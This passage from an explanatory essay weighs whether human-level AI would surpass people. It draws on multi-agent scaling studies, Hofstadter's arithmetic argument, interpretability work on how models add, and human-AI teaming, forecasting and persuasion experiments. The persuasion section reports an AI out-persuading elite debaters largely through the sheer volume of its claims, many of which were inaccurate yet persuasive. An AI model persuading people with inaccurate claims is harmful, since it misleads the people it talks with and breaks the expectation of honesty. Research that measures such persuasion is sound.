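| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams there invented separate jobs, such as checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up their budget on messages. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

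Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. A human-level AI would presumably pass that mark on most tasks, but the office tasks are an exception, and the statistical model behind the threshold explains less than half of the variation in the results. More importantly, each team had to share the amount of computation a single agent would have had. A developer who makes more copies usually adds hardware for them. The experiment therefore shows that splitting a fixed amount of computation often fails, but not how much teams could achieve with more.

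The overhead of co-ordination can outweigh the benefits of adding copies even without a fixed budget. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as copies of one model joined a team, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, fell by 27% on logical reasoning when the team grew from one agent to eight. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) placed teams of identical agents that had not practised together in a simulated world. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 18.1% of the possible score at the easy level, and the models averaged 6.2% at the hard level. The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks themselves, but models that did well at the basic tasks did not always co-ordinate well.

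Sotala's hope for perfect co-operation also depends on the copies' goals. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied games in which each player gains by leaving others to contribute to a shared benefit. When agents imitated the players who had earned the most, large groups tended to end up with poor results for everyone. Copies that work for competing owners might behave the same way, but copies with one owner and one goal have less reason to.

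These experiments do not come close to testing millions of human-level workers. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), one of the larger studies, uses up to 512 agents. Most of the experiments compare a team with a single agent, but the relevant comparison is with a human organisation, whose members also share errors and hold unproductive meetings. The port of Bun shows that dozens of copies can finish a large project quickly when the work is easy to divide and a good set of tests catches mistakes.

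### A superhuman group with human-level members

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a team does not demonstrate collective intelligence just by beating a single query to a model. Conversely, if a million copies of an AI together design a better aircraft than any human company could, it does not follow that any one copy is a better engineer than a person. The group could therefore exceed human intelligence even if none of its members did. A government worried about an AI-run company would care about the group's abilities, while a patient consulting one copy would care about that copy's judgement.

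Copying alone therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Kurzweil's. Copies of a human-level AI can together do a superhuman amount of work, and perhaps achieve superhuman results as an organisation, without any single copy improving. Pooled learning could improve each copy as well. If a thousand copies each spent a year in a different job and successfully merged what they had learned, each would have a thousand years of experience. They would need to keep learning after training without losing old skills, which current models do not yet do reliably.

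## Whether one mind could have both sets of strengths

Speed, memory and easy copying are strengths of computers in general. Premise 3 of the combination argument is that an AI able to think as people do would keep these strengths and could apply them in its thinking. Running on a computer wouldn't guarantee this, just as running on neurons doesn't let people use individual neurons to do arithmetic.

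### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter drew this comparison in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on self-reference in mathematics, art and minds. He asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and speculated that it might not. His main argument has five steps:

1. A brain's neurons do something like calculation, and they do a huge amount of it.
2. A person thinks in concepts, which arise from the activity of many neurons at once.
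3. The person has no access to individual neurons, and so can't load a column of figures into them and read off the total.
4. A thinking program would also have concepts, which would arise from a great many simple operations in the computer.
5. It too would lack access to the calculations beneath its thoughts, and might add as slowly as a person.

William Davis, in *Book Review*, quotes Hofstadter's parody of Descartes, which summarizes this idea: "I think, therefore I have no access to the level where I sum."

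Hofstadter had a second reason, the one Kurzweil reported in 1990. He expected a thinking program's associations with numbers to slow its arithmetic. A calculator stores the number 2 as a couple of bits, whereas a thinking program would have a full concept of 2, with links to pairs, even numbers, dominoes and the word "too".

The first three steps are convincing, but the move from step 4 to step 5 is not. People can't access their neurons because no nerve carries a chosen number to a chosen group of cells and brings back a total. A programmer can build that connection in a computer. Hofstadter worried that a mind able to reach the circuits that do its thinking would scramble itself. Writing grocery prices over the weights of a running model would certainly do that, but the computer can use other circuits for the sum. Davis complains that Hofstadter's picture of thoughts "floating" on the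 hardware remains a metaphor, and a metaphor can't show that connecting the two levels is impossible.

Hofstadter also speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered this thoroughly disproved by Deep Blue, the IBM program that played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue chose superb moves but couldn't have answered whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about levels, because Kasparov won that match by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later. Its play shows that a machine can calculate superbly without concepts, but isn't evidence about whether a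 machine with concepts would lose the ability to calculate.

### An emulation at normal speed

The best example in Hofstadter's favour is an emulation. Suppose that a laboratory emulates a bookkeeper and runs a single copy in real time. If the emulation is faithful, it is as capable as the bookkeeper at everything. The computer running it does $10^{18}$ operations a second, the low end of the range that Sotala collected for emulations.

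Someone now asks the emulation to multiply 347 by 86. It works out 347 times 80, tries to hold 27,760 in mind while it works out 347 times 6, and after perhaps a minute answers 29,842, or something close to it. In that minute the computer has done $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. One operation could have produced the answer, but the computer used them all to calculate which simulated neurons would fire. The computer's storage doesn't help the emulation either. The disk may hold an encyclopaedia, but the simulated bookkeeper can read it only through simulated eyes, one page at a time.

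An emulated human brain could match a person at everything and run on a machine with far greater speed and memory, yet not be superhuman at anything. That possibility refutes Kurzweil's claim that AI which reaches the human level will "necessarily" soar past it, but it doesn't show that such a system is likely. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the leading developers are building language models instead.

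The example also doesn't show that an emulation would stay level with people, because the laboratory chose to run only one unmodified copy at normal speed. If computation per dollar keeps growing by 50% a year, the same budget will buy ten times as much in under six years. The laboratory could use much of that to run the bookkeeper faster, since neurons work in parallel. It could also run more copies. Genewein and colleagues calculate that another decade of growth at the recent rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so developers could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run now, which is more copies than there are people. Emulations would gain less, because part of the growth comes from more efficient AI programs, which may not help with a faithful simulation of a brain.

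Editing the emulation would be harder. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) collected objections on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called Morendil made fun of the idea that an AI could find the line of its code that sets the size of its working memory and double the number. That size may result from how the whole system works rather than from any one line. This is especially true of an emulation, whose design nobody wrote or fully understands. Adding a part would probably be easier than changing one. Engineers might connect a calculator to the simulated nerves, and the bookkeeper might learn to use it, much as deaf people learn to hear with a cochlear implant.

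### The exchange between faul_sname and Logos01

Two other commenters on the same post, faul_sname and Logos01, argued about whether a human-level AI would have machine strengths from the start. faul_sname claimed that even a single AI equal to a person would far exceed people in certain domains. Logos01 replied that nobody could take this for granted, since an emulation would presumably have the same capacities as a brain. faul_sname counted emulations as humans, not AIs, and expected most other designs to have a different spread of abilities and to be especially strong in areas where programs already beat people, such as mathematics and chess.

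faul_sname's main argument was that people are astonishingly bad at some things. A notebook greatly improves a person's memory, which shows how poor the memory was, since a notebook is hardly a sophisticated device. An AI that used as much computation as a brain would therefore "almost certainly" be much better at whatever people do worst. Logos01 called this invalid. Such an AI would quite likely have to repeat all the computation that goes on in a person, and it might be no better than a person at using calculators or databases. A word processor runs on a computer, Logos01 added, but that doesn't enable it to beat video games.

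faul_sname then set out the case in steps. An emulation could do at least as well as a person with a computer and the programming language Python. A person uses that computer very inefficiently, by turning thoughts into code, code into keystrokes, and patterns of light on a screen back into meaning. More direct connections must be possible, and an AI could have them. Logos01 answered that any connection needs some translation, that people formulate sentences hardly faster than they speak them, and that shorthand typists already keep up with speech. Early emulations might also run more slowly than brains, as simulations of neurons did at the time. faul_sname replied that directness is a matter of degree. A pocket calculator gives the same answer as a service that replies by post in four to six weeks, but it is far more useful.

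Logos01 was right that a program can't use a calculator just because both run on the same computer, but the argument about computation is weaker. If a brain does $10^{15}$ operations a second, a person who takes a minute to do a multiplication uses $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, while a processor needs one. An AI with the same amount of computation as a brain could set aside a billionth of it and do a million multiplications a second, with no noticeable loss to the rest of its thinking. It would need a connection to the part that does the multiplying, which engineers can supply.

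Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "human-equivalent". Logos01 thought it nearly true by definition that a human-equivalent AI would be no better than a person at any given function, and pointed out that the term covers both Karl Childers, the intellectually disabled hero of the film *Sling Blade*, and Sherlock Holmes. faul_sname objected that if the term required equal ability in every domain, it would cover little besides humans and emulations of them. That seems right, because developers would be unlikely to match human limits exactly by accident.

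### How language models do arithmetic

Neither commenter could test these claims in 2011. Language models now allow a partial test, because they work with concepts of a sort and run on hardware built for arithmetic. To produce one token, Qwen3-8B multiplies its weights by its internal values, which takes about eight billion multiplications, roughly one for each weight. But if a user asks for 36 + 59, no circuit in the chip receives those two numbers and adds them.

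In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke down the model's activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and followed how one feature affected the next. The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Combining the two results gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

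When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. It had learned that explanation from human text but had learned to add in some other way. This is close to what Hofstadter predicted, since the model couldn't report how it added, let alone have the chip do the addition directly.

His second reason is weaker. A language model spends about the same time on a token whether "2" has one association or a thousand, so rich concepts needn't slow it down. They can even help it use addition in text that isn't written as a sum, which a calculator can't do. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for adding a 6 and a 9 also became active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal volume, which depends on the volume number and the year the journal began.

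Other models add in ways that schools don't teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a spiral that completes a turn every 10 or 100 numbers, for example. The models add by combining rotations, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward five hours from nine o'clock brings it to two. Such methods can be accurate for the small numbers common in training text.

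Long numbers are harder. Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The usual written method for two numbers of $n$ digits needs $n^2$ products of single digits, and one mistake normally spoils the answer. If a system gets each product right with probability $q$, and does everything else perfectly, its chance of a correct answer is $q^{n^2}$:

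| Digits in each number | Single-digit products | Correct if $q$ = 99% | Correct if $q$ = 99.9% | Correct if $q$ = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 91% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 81 | 44% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 20 | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 96% |

People have the same difficulty, but a processor almost never does. Newer models do better than GPT-4 did partly because they write out their working before they answer. Information passes through a model's layers in one direction only, so writing out the working gives the model more steps. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network without loops. However, a model that reads its own working does have a kind of loop.

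With suitable training, even a tiny model can do long multiplication without writing out the steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) trained one on worked examples and gradually removed the working. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with little over 100 million weights, reached up to 99% accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication. Ordinary training failed beyond four digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained in the same gradual way and found that it stored the products of pairs of digits and retrieved them later. A model with ordinary training had learned a method that ignored some of the relevant digits. Training it to predict the running total as well largely fixed the problem. Poor arithmetic therefore seems to result from how developers train these models, rather than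 being unavoidable in any system with concepts.

### Calculators and code

Developers rarely need to go to that trouble, because a model can call a calculator even though it still has no access to the level where it "sums". The model writes a short program or a request in a fixed format, separate software runs it on the processor, and the result appears in the model's context window as text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes 78 tokens a second, so a 40-token request takes it about half a second.

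*PAL* (2023), an early experiment by Luyu Gao and colleagues, measured how much a language model gains when a computer does its arithmetic. The researchers took arithmetic word problems written for schoolchildren and replaced the numbers with much longer ones. When OpenAI's Codex model wrote out its reasoning in words, its score fell from about 66% to less than 25%. When it wrote a Python program for each problem and a computer ran it, the score fell only from 72% to 61%. Codex is long obsolete, but the experiment shows that most of the drop caused by long numbers came from calculation, which the computer could do instead.

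Hofstadter foresaw AI with a built-in calculator but wasn't impressed. He wrote that it would join a reliable but mindless part to an intelligent but fallible one, and that anyone who wanted right answers should use the calculator alone. That works for someone who already knows which sum to enter, but a calculator can't read a word problem. Suppose that a model sets up 95% of problems correctly but gets only half of the long calculations right. By itself it solves 47.5% of the problems, and with a calculator it solves 95%. It still fails on the problems it misreads. It also has to recognise when it needs the calculator, and may not use it when it is confident of a wrong answer.

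The same arrangement works for more than arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues note that many of the AI-written mathematical manuscripts they list come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small checking program verifies every step. The model supplies the ideas, and the checker catches faulty reasoning that a human referee might miss, although it doesn't verify that the theorem is the intended one. Their list also includes AlphaEvolve, by Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). A language model proposes changes to a program, ordinary software runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

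In AlphaEvolve, fast and exact testing improves what the model invents, which is the kind of combination premise 3 requires. This works because a program can score the answer. The processor's exactness helps much less with work that no program can score, such as a eulogy or a peace proposal.

### Lawrence's trade-off

Access is not the only difficulty for premise 3. Lawrence's worry is that a machine without the human communication bottleneck might never form human-like abstractions. In *Living Together* (2017), he compares how much a mind computes with how much it can communicate, and calls the ratio its embodiment factor. He puts human communication at around 2,000 bits a minute in his later talks and writing. With a brain at $10^{15}$ operations a second, that comes to

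$$\frac{60 \times 10^{15}}{2{,}000} = 3 \times 10^{13}$$

operations for every bit communicated. An AI chip that did as many operations and had a one-gigabit connection would do only a million per bit.

A language model can communicate much less per operation than the chip it runs on. Epoch AI used an estimate that GPT-5 does 100 to 600 billion operations per token. If it chooses each token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a token can carry at most about 18 bits, so the model does between 6 and 33 billion operations per bit. That is thousands of times as many as the chip does with a fast connection, but about a thousand times fewer than a person does. The comparison is rough, because the model also keeps internal values from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to put everything it has worked out into words.

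Limited storage also pushes a model towards abstraction. Qwen3-8B's developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 140 trillion bytes of text, while its weights take up 16 billion bytes. The text is about nine thousand times larger than the weights, so the model can't memorise it all and has to find regularities. The text is also already full of abstractions that people formed under Lawrence's bottleneck.

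There is good evidence that models learn some human abstractions. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and opposites became active in all three languages, so the model's representation of "opposite" wasn't specific to one language. This supports the reply by Genewein and colleagues that training on human data passes on at least some human abstractions. Whether human concepts also limit what such a model can think is a separate question.

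AlphaZero is harder for Lawrence to explain, because it learned chess without human examples and without communicating with anyone. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) could still read many human chess concepts from the network's internal values, including the worth of the pieces and threats to the king. Chess is a limited setting with fixed rules, and the network may not use the concepts that researchers can read from it. But at least some abstractions seem to form because they are useful for the task, regardless of the speed of communication.

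Lawrence's point is stronger for abstractions about other people. Someone who can't see into a colleague's mind has to build a model of it. A million copies with shared weights might never have to explain anything to one another, and if they learned mainly from one another, they might not get better at understanding anyone else. Developers could avoid this by training them with people. Once a system has such abstractions, a faster connection won't remove them, so the trade-off affects how a system learns more than which strengths it can combine afterwards.

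### Joining deliberate thought to automatic routines

A tool call connects a model to its tool only loosely, because the model has to stop, write a request in words or code, and read the reply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought a closer connection was possible. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divides a mind into five levels, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In people, deliberation can't rearrange the levels below it. An AI's designers, or the AI itself, could build new fast routines at the lower levels and connect them to its deliberate thinking.

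Yudkowsky's example was a mind that combined Kasparov with Deep Blue. It might wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while an automatic search went through a million moves, and then find the answer in its thoughts, without consciously examining a billion positions a second. With closer integration, it would simply see a position as promising or dangerous, and that impression would already include the results of the search. Human vision is similar. People don't consciously calculate the distance to a cup, because the visual system has already estimated it by the time they see the cup. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might have a comparable sense for computer code, whereas human programmers use brains that evolved for other purposes.

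This is a better answer to Hofstadter than the pocket calculator, because deliberate thought needs only the results of the sums, in a form it can use, and not access to the level where they happen. AlphaZero, which combines its network's quick judgement with a search, shows that the idea can work on a small scale. It convincingly beat Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. It would not have won with its judgement alone, or with so small a search and cruder judgement.

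Chess suits this method unusually well because a program can list every legal move and determine who has won at the end. A negotiator would also benefit from instantly sensing how a million possible offers might turn out, but developers would first need a program that predicts how the other side will react. That program would have to understand people about as well as the negotiator does. It would make predictions quickly, but any mistake it made about the other side could affect all million of them.

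## Comparison with people who use computers

If an AI keeps the machine strengths and can apply them to human kinds of thinking, it exceeds human intelligence by premise 4, because it matches people at everything and beats them at something important. The objection is that people already have the same strengths when they use computers, so a human-level AI would have no advantage over a person with the same tools. Anyone with a phone can multiply long numbers without error, look up almost any fact, and have a language model read a thousand pages in seconds.

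In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who act with its help, because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. They think the important quality is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people owe most of their power to technology. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but would seem "superintelligent" beside them.

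That is a fair description of what technology has done for people, but if a person gets credit for what a calculator does, an AI that uses one should too. The objection then succeeds only if people get as much out of the tools as the AI does.

### The same tools at different speeds

Faster access to a computer improves the quality of work when there is more worth looking up than a person has time for. A person looking something up has to type a question, scan the results and read a page, which might take 30 seconds. Suppose an AI does it in one second. If a tax return needs 40 look-ups, the person spends 20 minutes on them and the AI 40 seconds, but they produce the same return. If a legal case requires checking a thousand earlier judgments, the AI needs 17 minutes and the person more than eight hours. A lawyer with only an afternoon would get through fewer than half and might miss the one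 that decides the case.

To test whether an AI outperforms a person with a computer only because it has quicker access to the tools, researchers could give both the same tools and problem, then allow the person more and more time. If the person catches up when given 30 times as long, for example, the AI's lead came from quicker access. If no amount of time is enough, the AI has some ability that neither the person nor the tools can supply. Researchers could also run the test by slowing the AI to the person's pace.

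Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) informally estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. That is about 80 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week. The writer, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, also argues that forecasters often rely on judgement only because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do the full analysis, so its speed partly makes up for weaker judgement. This is one person's impression, and not an independent one, but it describes how quicker access could lead to better answers.

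Better connections between people and computers might narrow the gap. In Scientific American, Kurzweil expected brain implants to improve people's memory and thinking during the 2020s, and he expected people to merge with their technology eventually. An implant that sent search results to the brain would save its owner from typing, but the owner would still understand the results at the speed of a human brain.

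### A standard that moves

People who use computers perform better as their tools improve, so an AI that outperforms a person with a search engine may not outperform a person with a language model. Genewein and colleagues propose two ways to address this problem.

The first is to fix the tools at a certain date, as they do by allowing their tens of thousands of experts only the technology of 2010. The same method works for a single person. A bookkeeper in 2010 had spreadsheets and a search engine but no language model, so the question of whether an AI keeps better books than that bookkeeper has a definite answer. But the year is arbitrary, and the answer is of little use to a firm choosing today between an AI and a bookkeeper who uses one.

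The second remedy is to ask whether people still add anything. On this test an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. Write $V(A)$ for the AI's score, $V(H)$ for the people's, and $V(A+H)$ for the score of both together. Premise 4 compares $V(A)$ with $V(H)$, while the added-people test compares $V(A+H)$ with $V(A)$. People can always leave the AI's work as it is, or ignore it, so if they choose well,

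$$V(A+H) \geq \max\big(V(A),\, V(H)\big).$$

An AI can therefore never outscore people who use that same AI perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor are right in this sense, but this would be true even if the people only passed on the AI's answers. The interesting question is whether the people improve on those answers.

Genewein and colleagues think the added-people test sets the higher bar, perhaps much higher if AI greatly increases what people can do. They prefer the fixed bar, partly because the added-people test is easy to misunderstand. Even if people could no longer improve an AI's thinking, they would still be needed to get work out of it that they find worthwhile. They also expect the balance to shift toward AI over time, since faster computers help people but help AI more.

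The added-people test is easy to apply to a single task. For example, human help doesn't make a pocket calculator better at long division. For most work, the answer depends on how well people and AI combine in practice.

### When people and AI work together

Real teams often fail to satisfy the inequality. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

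| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended strongly on which of the two was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it.

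One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, and people had always picked the right answer when either had it, the combined scores would have been 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People identifying birds with the AI's advice came close to that maximum, but those judging reviews would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

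Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Dividing the work in advance might help more, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The gain for creative tasks could easily be due to chance too, although the difference between creative tasks and tasks that involved choosing was statistically significant.

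These experiments are older than today's models, and they exclude tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, where a team might gain most. Many participants also had little chance to get to know the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people can't adapt how they work with AI unless they learn from experience, and that researchers should test this directly. Practised teams may well do better than the averages in these experiments. But where the AI was better than the person, the typical aided human was still worse than the AI, which is evidence that people don't automatically gain the strengths of the tools they use.

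### Teams in chess

In chess, people could still improve a machine's play for years after machines had overtaken them. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was in deciding what their programs should examine. According to Kasparov, Hydra, a computer built specially for chess, was no match in that event for a strong player with a weak laptop.

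The programs of 2005 were thus better than nearly everyone on earth and still failed the added-people test. As they improved, a human partner had fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose a program makes a mistake in one move out of 20, and its partner catches half of these mistakes but also wrongly overrules one good move in 100. Over 2,000 moves, the partner corrects 50 mistakes and adds 19. If a later program makes a mistake only once in 1,000 moves, the same partner corrects one and adds about 20. The later program would therefore play better alone, even though the partner is as good at chess as before.

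Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person teamed with a chess AI can now hardly do better than defer to it, though no single match marks the change. They disagree with believers in superintelligence about how many other tasks are like chess.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

They think there are few. In their view, the main human limitation is speed, which decides chess but doesn't matter in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. Many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning chance limits how well anyone can do, and they believe people are already close to that limit.

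They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans ..." at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

The word "simple" keeps the prediction testable, because people who could consult the best AI forecasters could copy their answers and never fall far behind. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, already counts the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false, but the results from 2026 are more mixed.

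### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

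In another condition, the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' writing speed and shortened its messages to match theirs. The table shows how much each persuader changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
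| AI at the debaters' pace and length | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |

When the AI had to slow down to the person's pace, it lost its entire lead. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so the AI seems to have won by supplying more material rather than by finding better arguments than a world champion could. A debater writing at the usual pace would need almost nine minutes to produce one reply as long as the AI's.

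On a strict view, the AI was no more skilled at persuasion, but conversations take place in real time, so being able to say five times as much is a real advantage. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed is irrelevant in most areas. The result also suggests that trained people were not near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, since none of the 275 people whom the researchers assessed individually in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Earlier studies cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found AI more persuasive than political consultants and than people paid to persuade.

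However, the experiment does not meet all the prediction's conditions. The debaters were trained, but each worked alone and with very little help. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, and nobody could start typing a reply while waiting for the other person's message. The gap was mainly in volume, so a team with one member finding facts, another writing, and a file of prepared paragraphs might close much of it.

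No one acted against their own interests either. The closest test was another experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test of this kind, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or betray an employer would be a much harder test.

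When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments come closer to comparing AI with people who use computers. Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, held one between January and April 2026. It compared ten professional forecasters with the best of 173 bots, which are mostly language models inside programs that search the news and combine several forecasts. On the 99 questions both answered, the professionals were ahead by 1.25 points, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The margin of error was about 3.6 points either way, so the lead may have been luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

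The people in this tournament were trained, but they were a team only in the statistical sense that Metaculus pooled their separate forecasts, usually by taking the median. People who argue over the evidence together might do better. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of studies by Metaculus and others, notes that the professionals use language models too. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. Such help goes well beyond "simple automated tools", which makes it more impressive that the bots nearly matched the professionals. The questions also covered a broader range than the prediction did, from elections to how many cars Tesla would deliver.

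Later results favour AI a little more. The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's AI came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning in the summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won on 5 September and other AIs came second and fifth. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a larger and continually updated test, concluded in July that the best AI systems had matched top human forecasters.

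Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people at forecasting. That prediction allows for parity, and no tournament has yet shown AI with a clear lead over a team of trained people. People may also keep an advantage on harder kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but that experts believe it still trails them on conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The prediction has therefore held so far, though by a much smaller margin than it would have a year earlier.

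An AI that forecasts only as accurately as a person can still do much more work. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A leading human forecaster gave a similar estimate of 5 to 10%, but hiring a team of such forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI can also look for mistaken prices in hundreds of betting markets a week, while a person might need several hours to study one. This capacity probably explains, more than accuracy does, how one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

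The spring tournament also gives a hint about whether adding people would improve on the bots alone. The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the totals were almost even. The two teams evidently did well on different questions, so a forecast that drew on both might be more accurate than either team's. Metaculus could check this by pooling all the forecasts and comparing the result with the bots' forecasts alone. If the pooled forecasts were no more accurate, forecasting would resemble chess, where adding a person no longer improves on the computer alone.

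## Whether progress could level off near human ability

AI forecasters roughly matched the best human ones in 2026, and it is too early to tell whether they will surpass them. The same uncertainty applies to AI in general. If abilities such as judgement and planning stopped improving once they matched people's, any further lead would have to come from speed, memory and copying. If these abilities kept improving, AI would eventually surpass people even if the combination argument failed.

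Shortages of chips, money or electricity could hold AI back at any level of ability, and so could new laws. A halt near the human level in particular needs a cause that involves people. Progress might stop there because AI learns mainly from human work, or because people have to judge what it produces.

### The narrow-range argument

Some writers expect AI to pass through the range of human ability too quickly for anyone to notice a pause. They argue that the brains of the slowest and the cleverest people are almost identical, so everyone from the village idiot to Einstein would fit into a narrow band on a scale of all possible minds. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, discusses a version of this argument by Yudkowsky.

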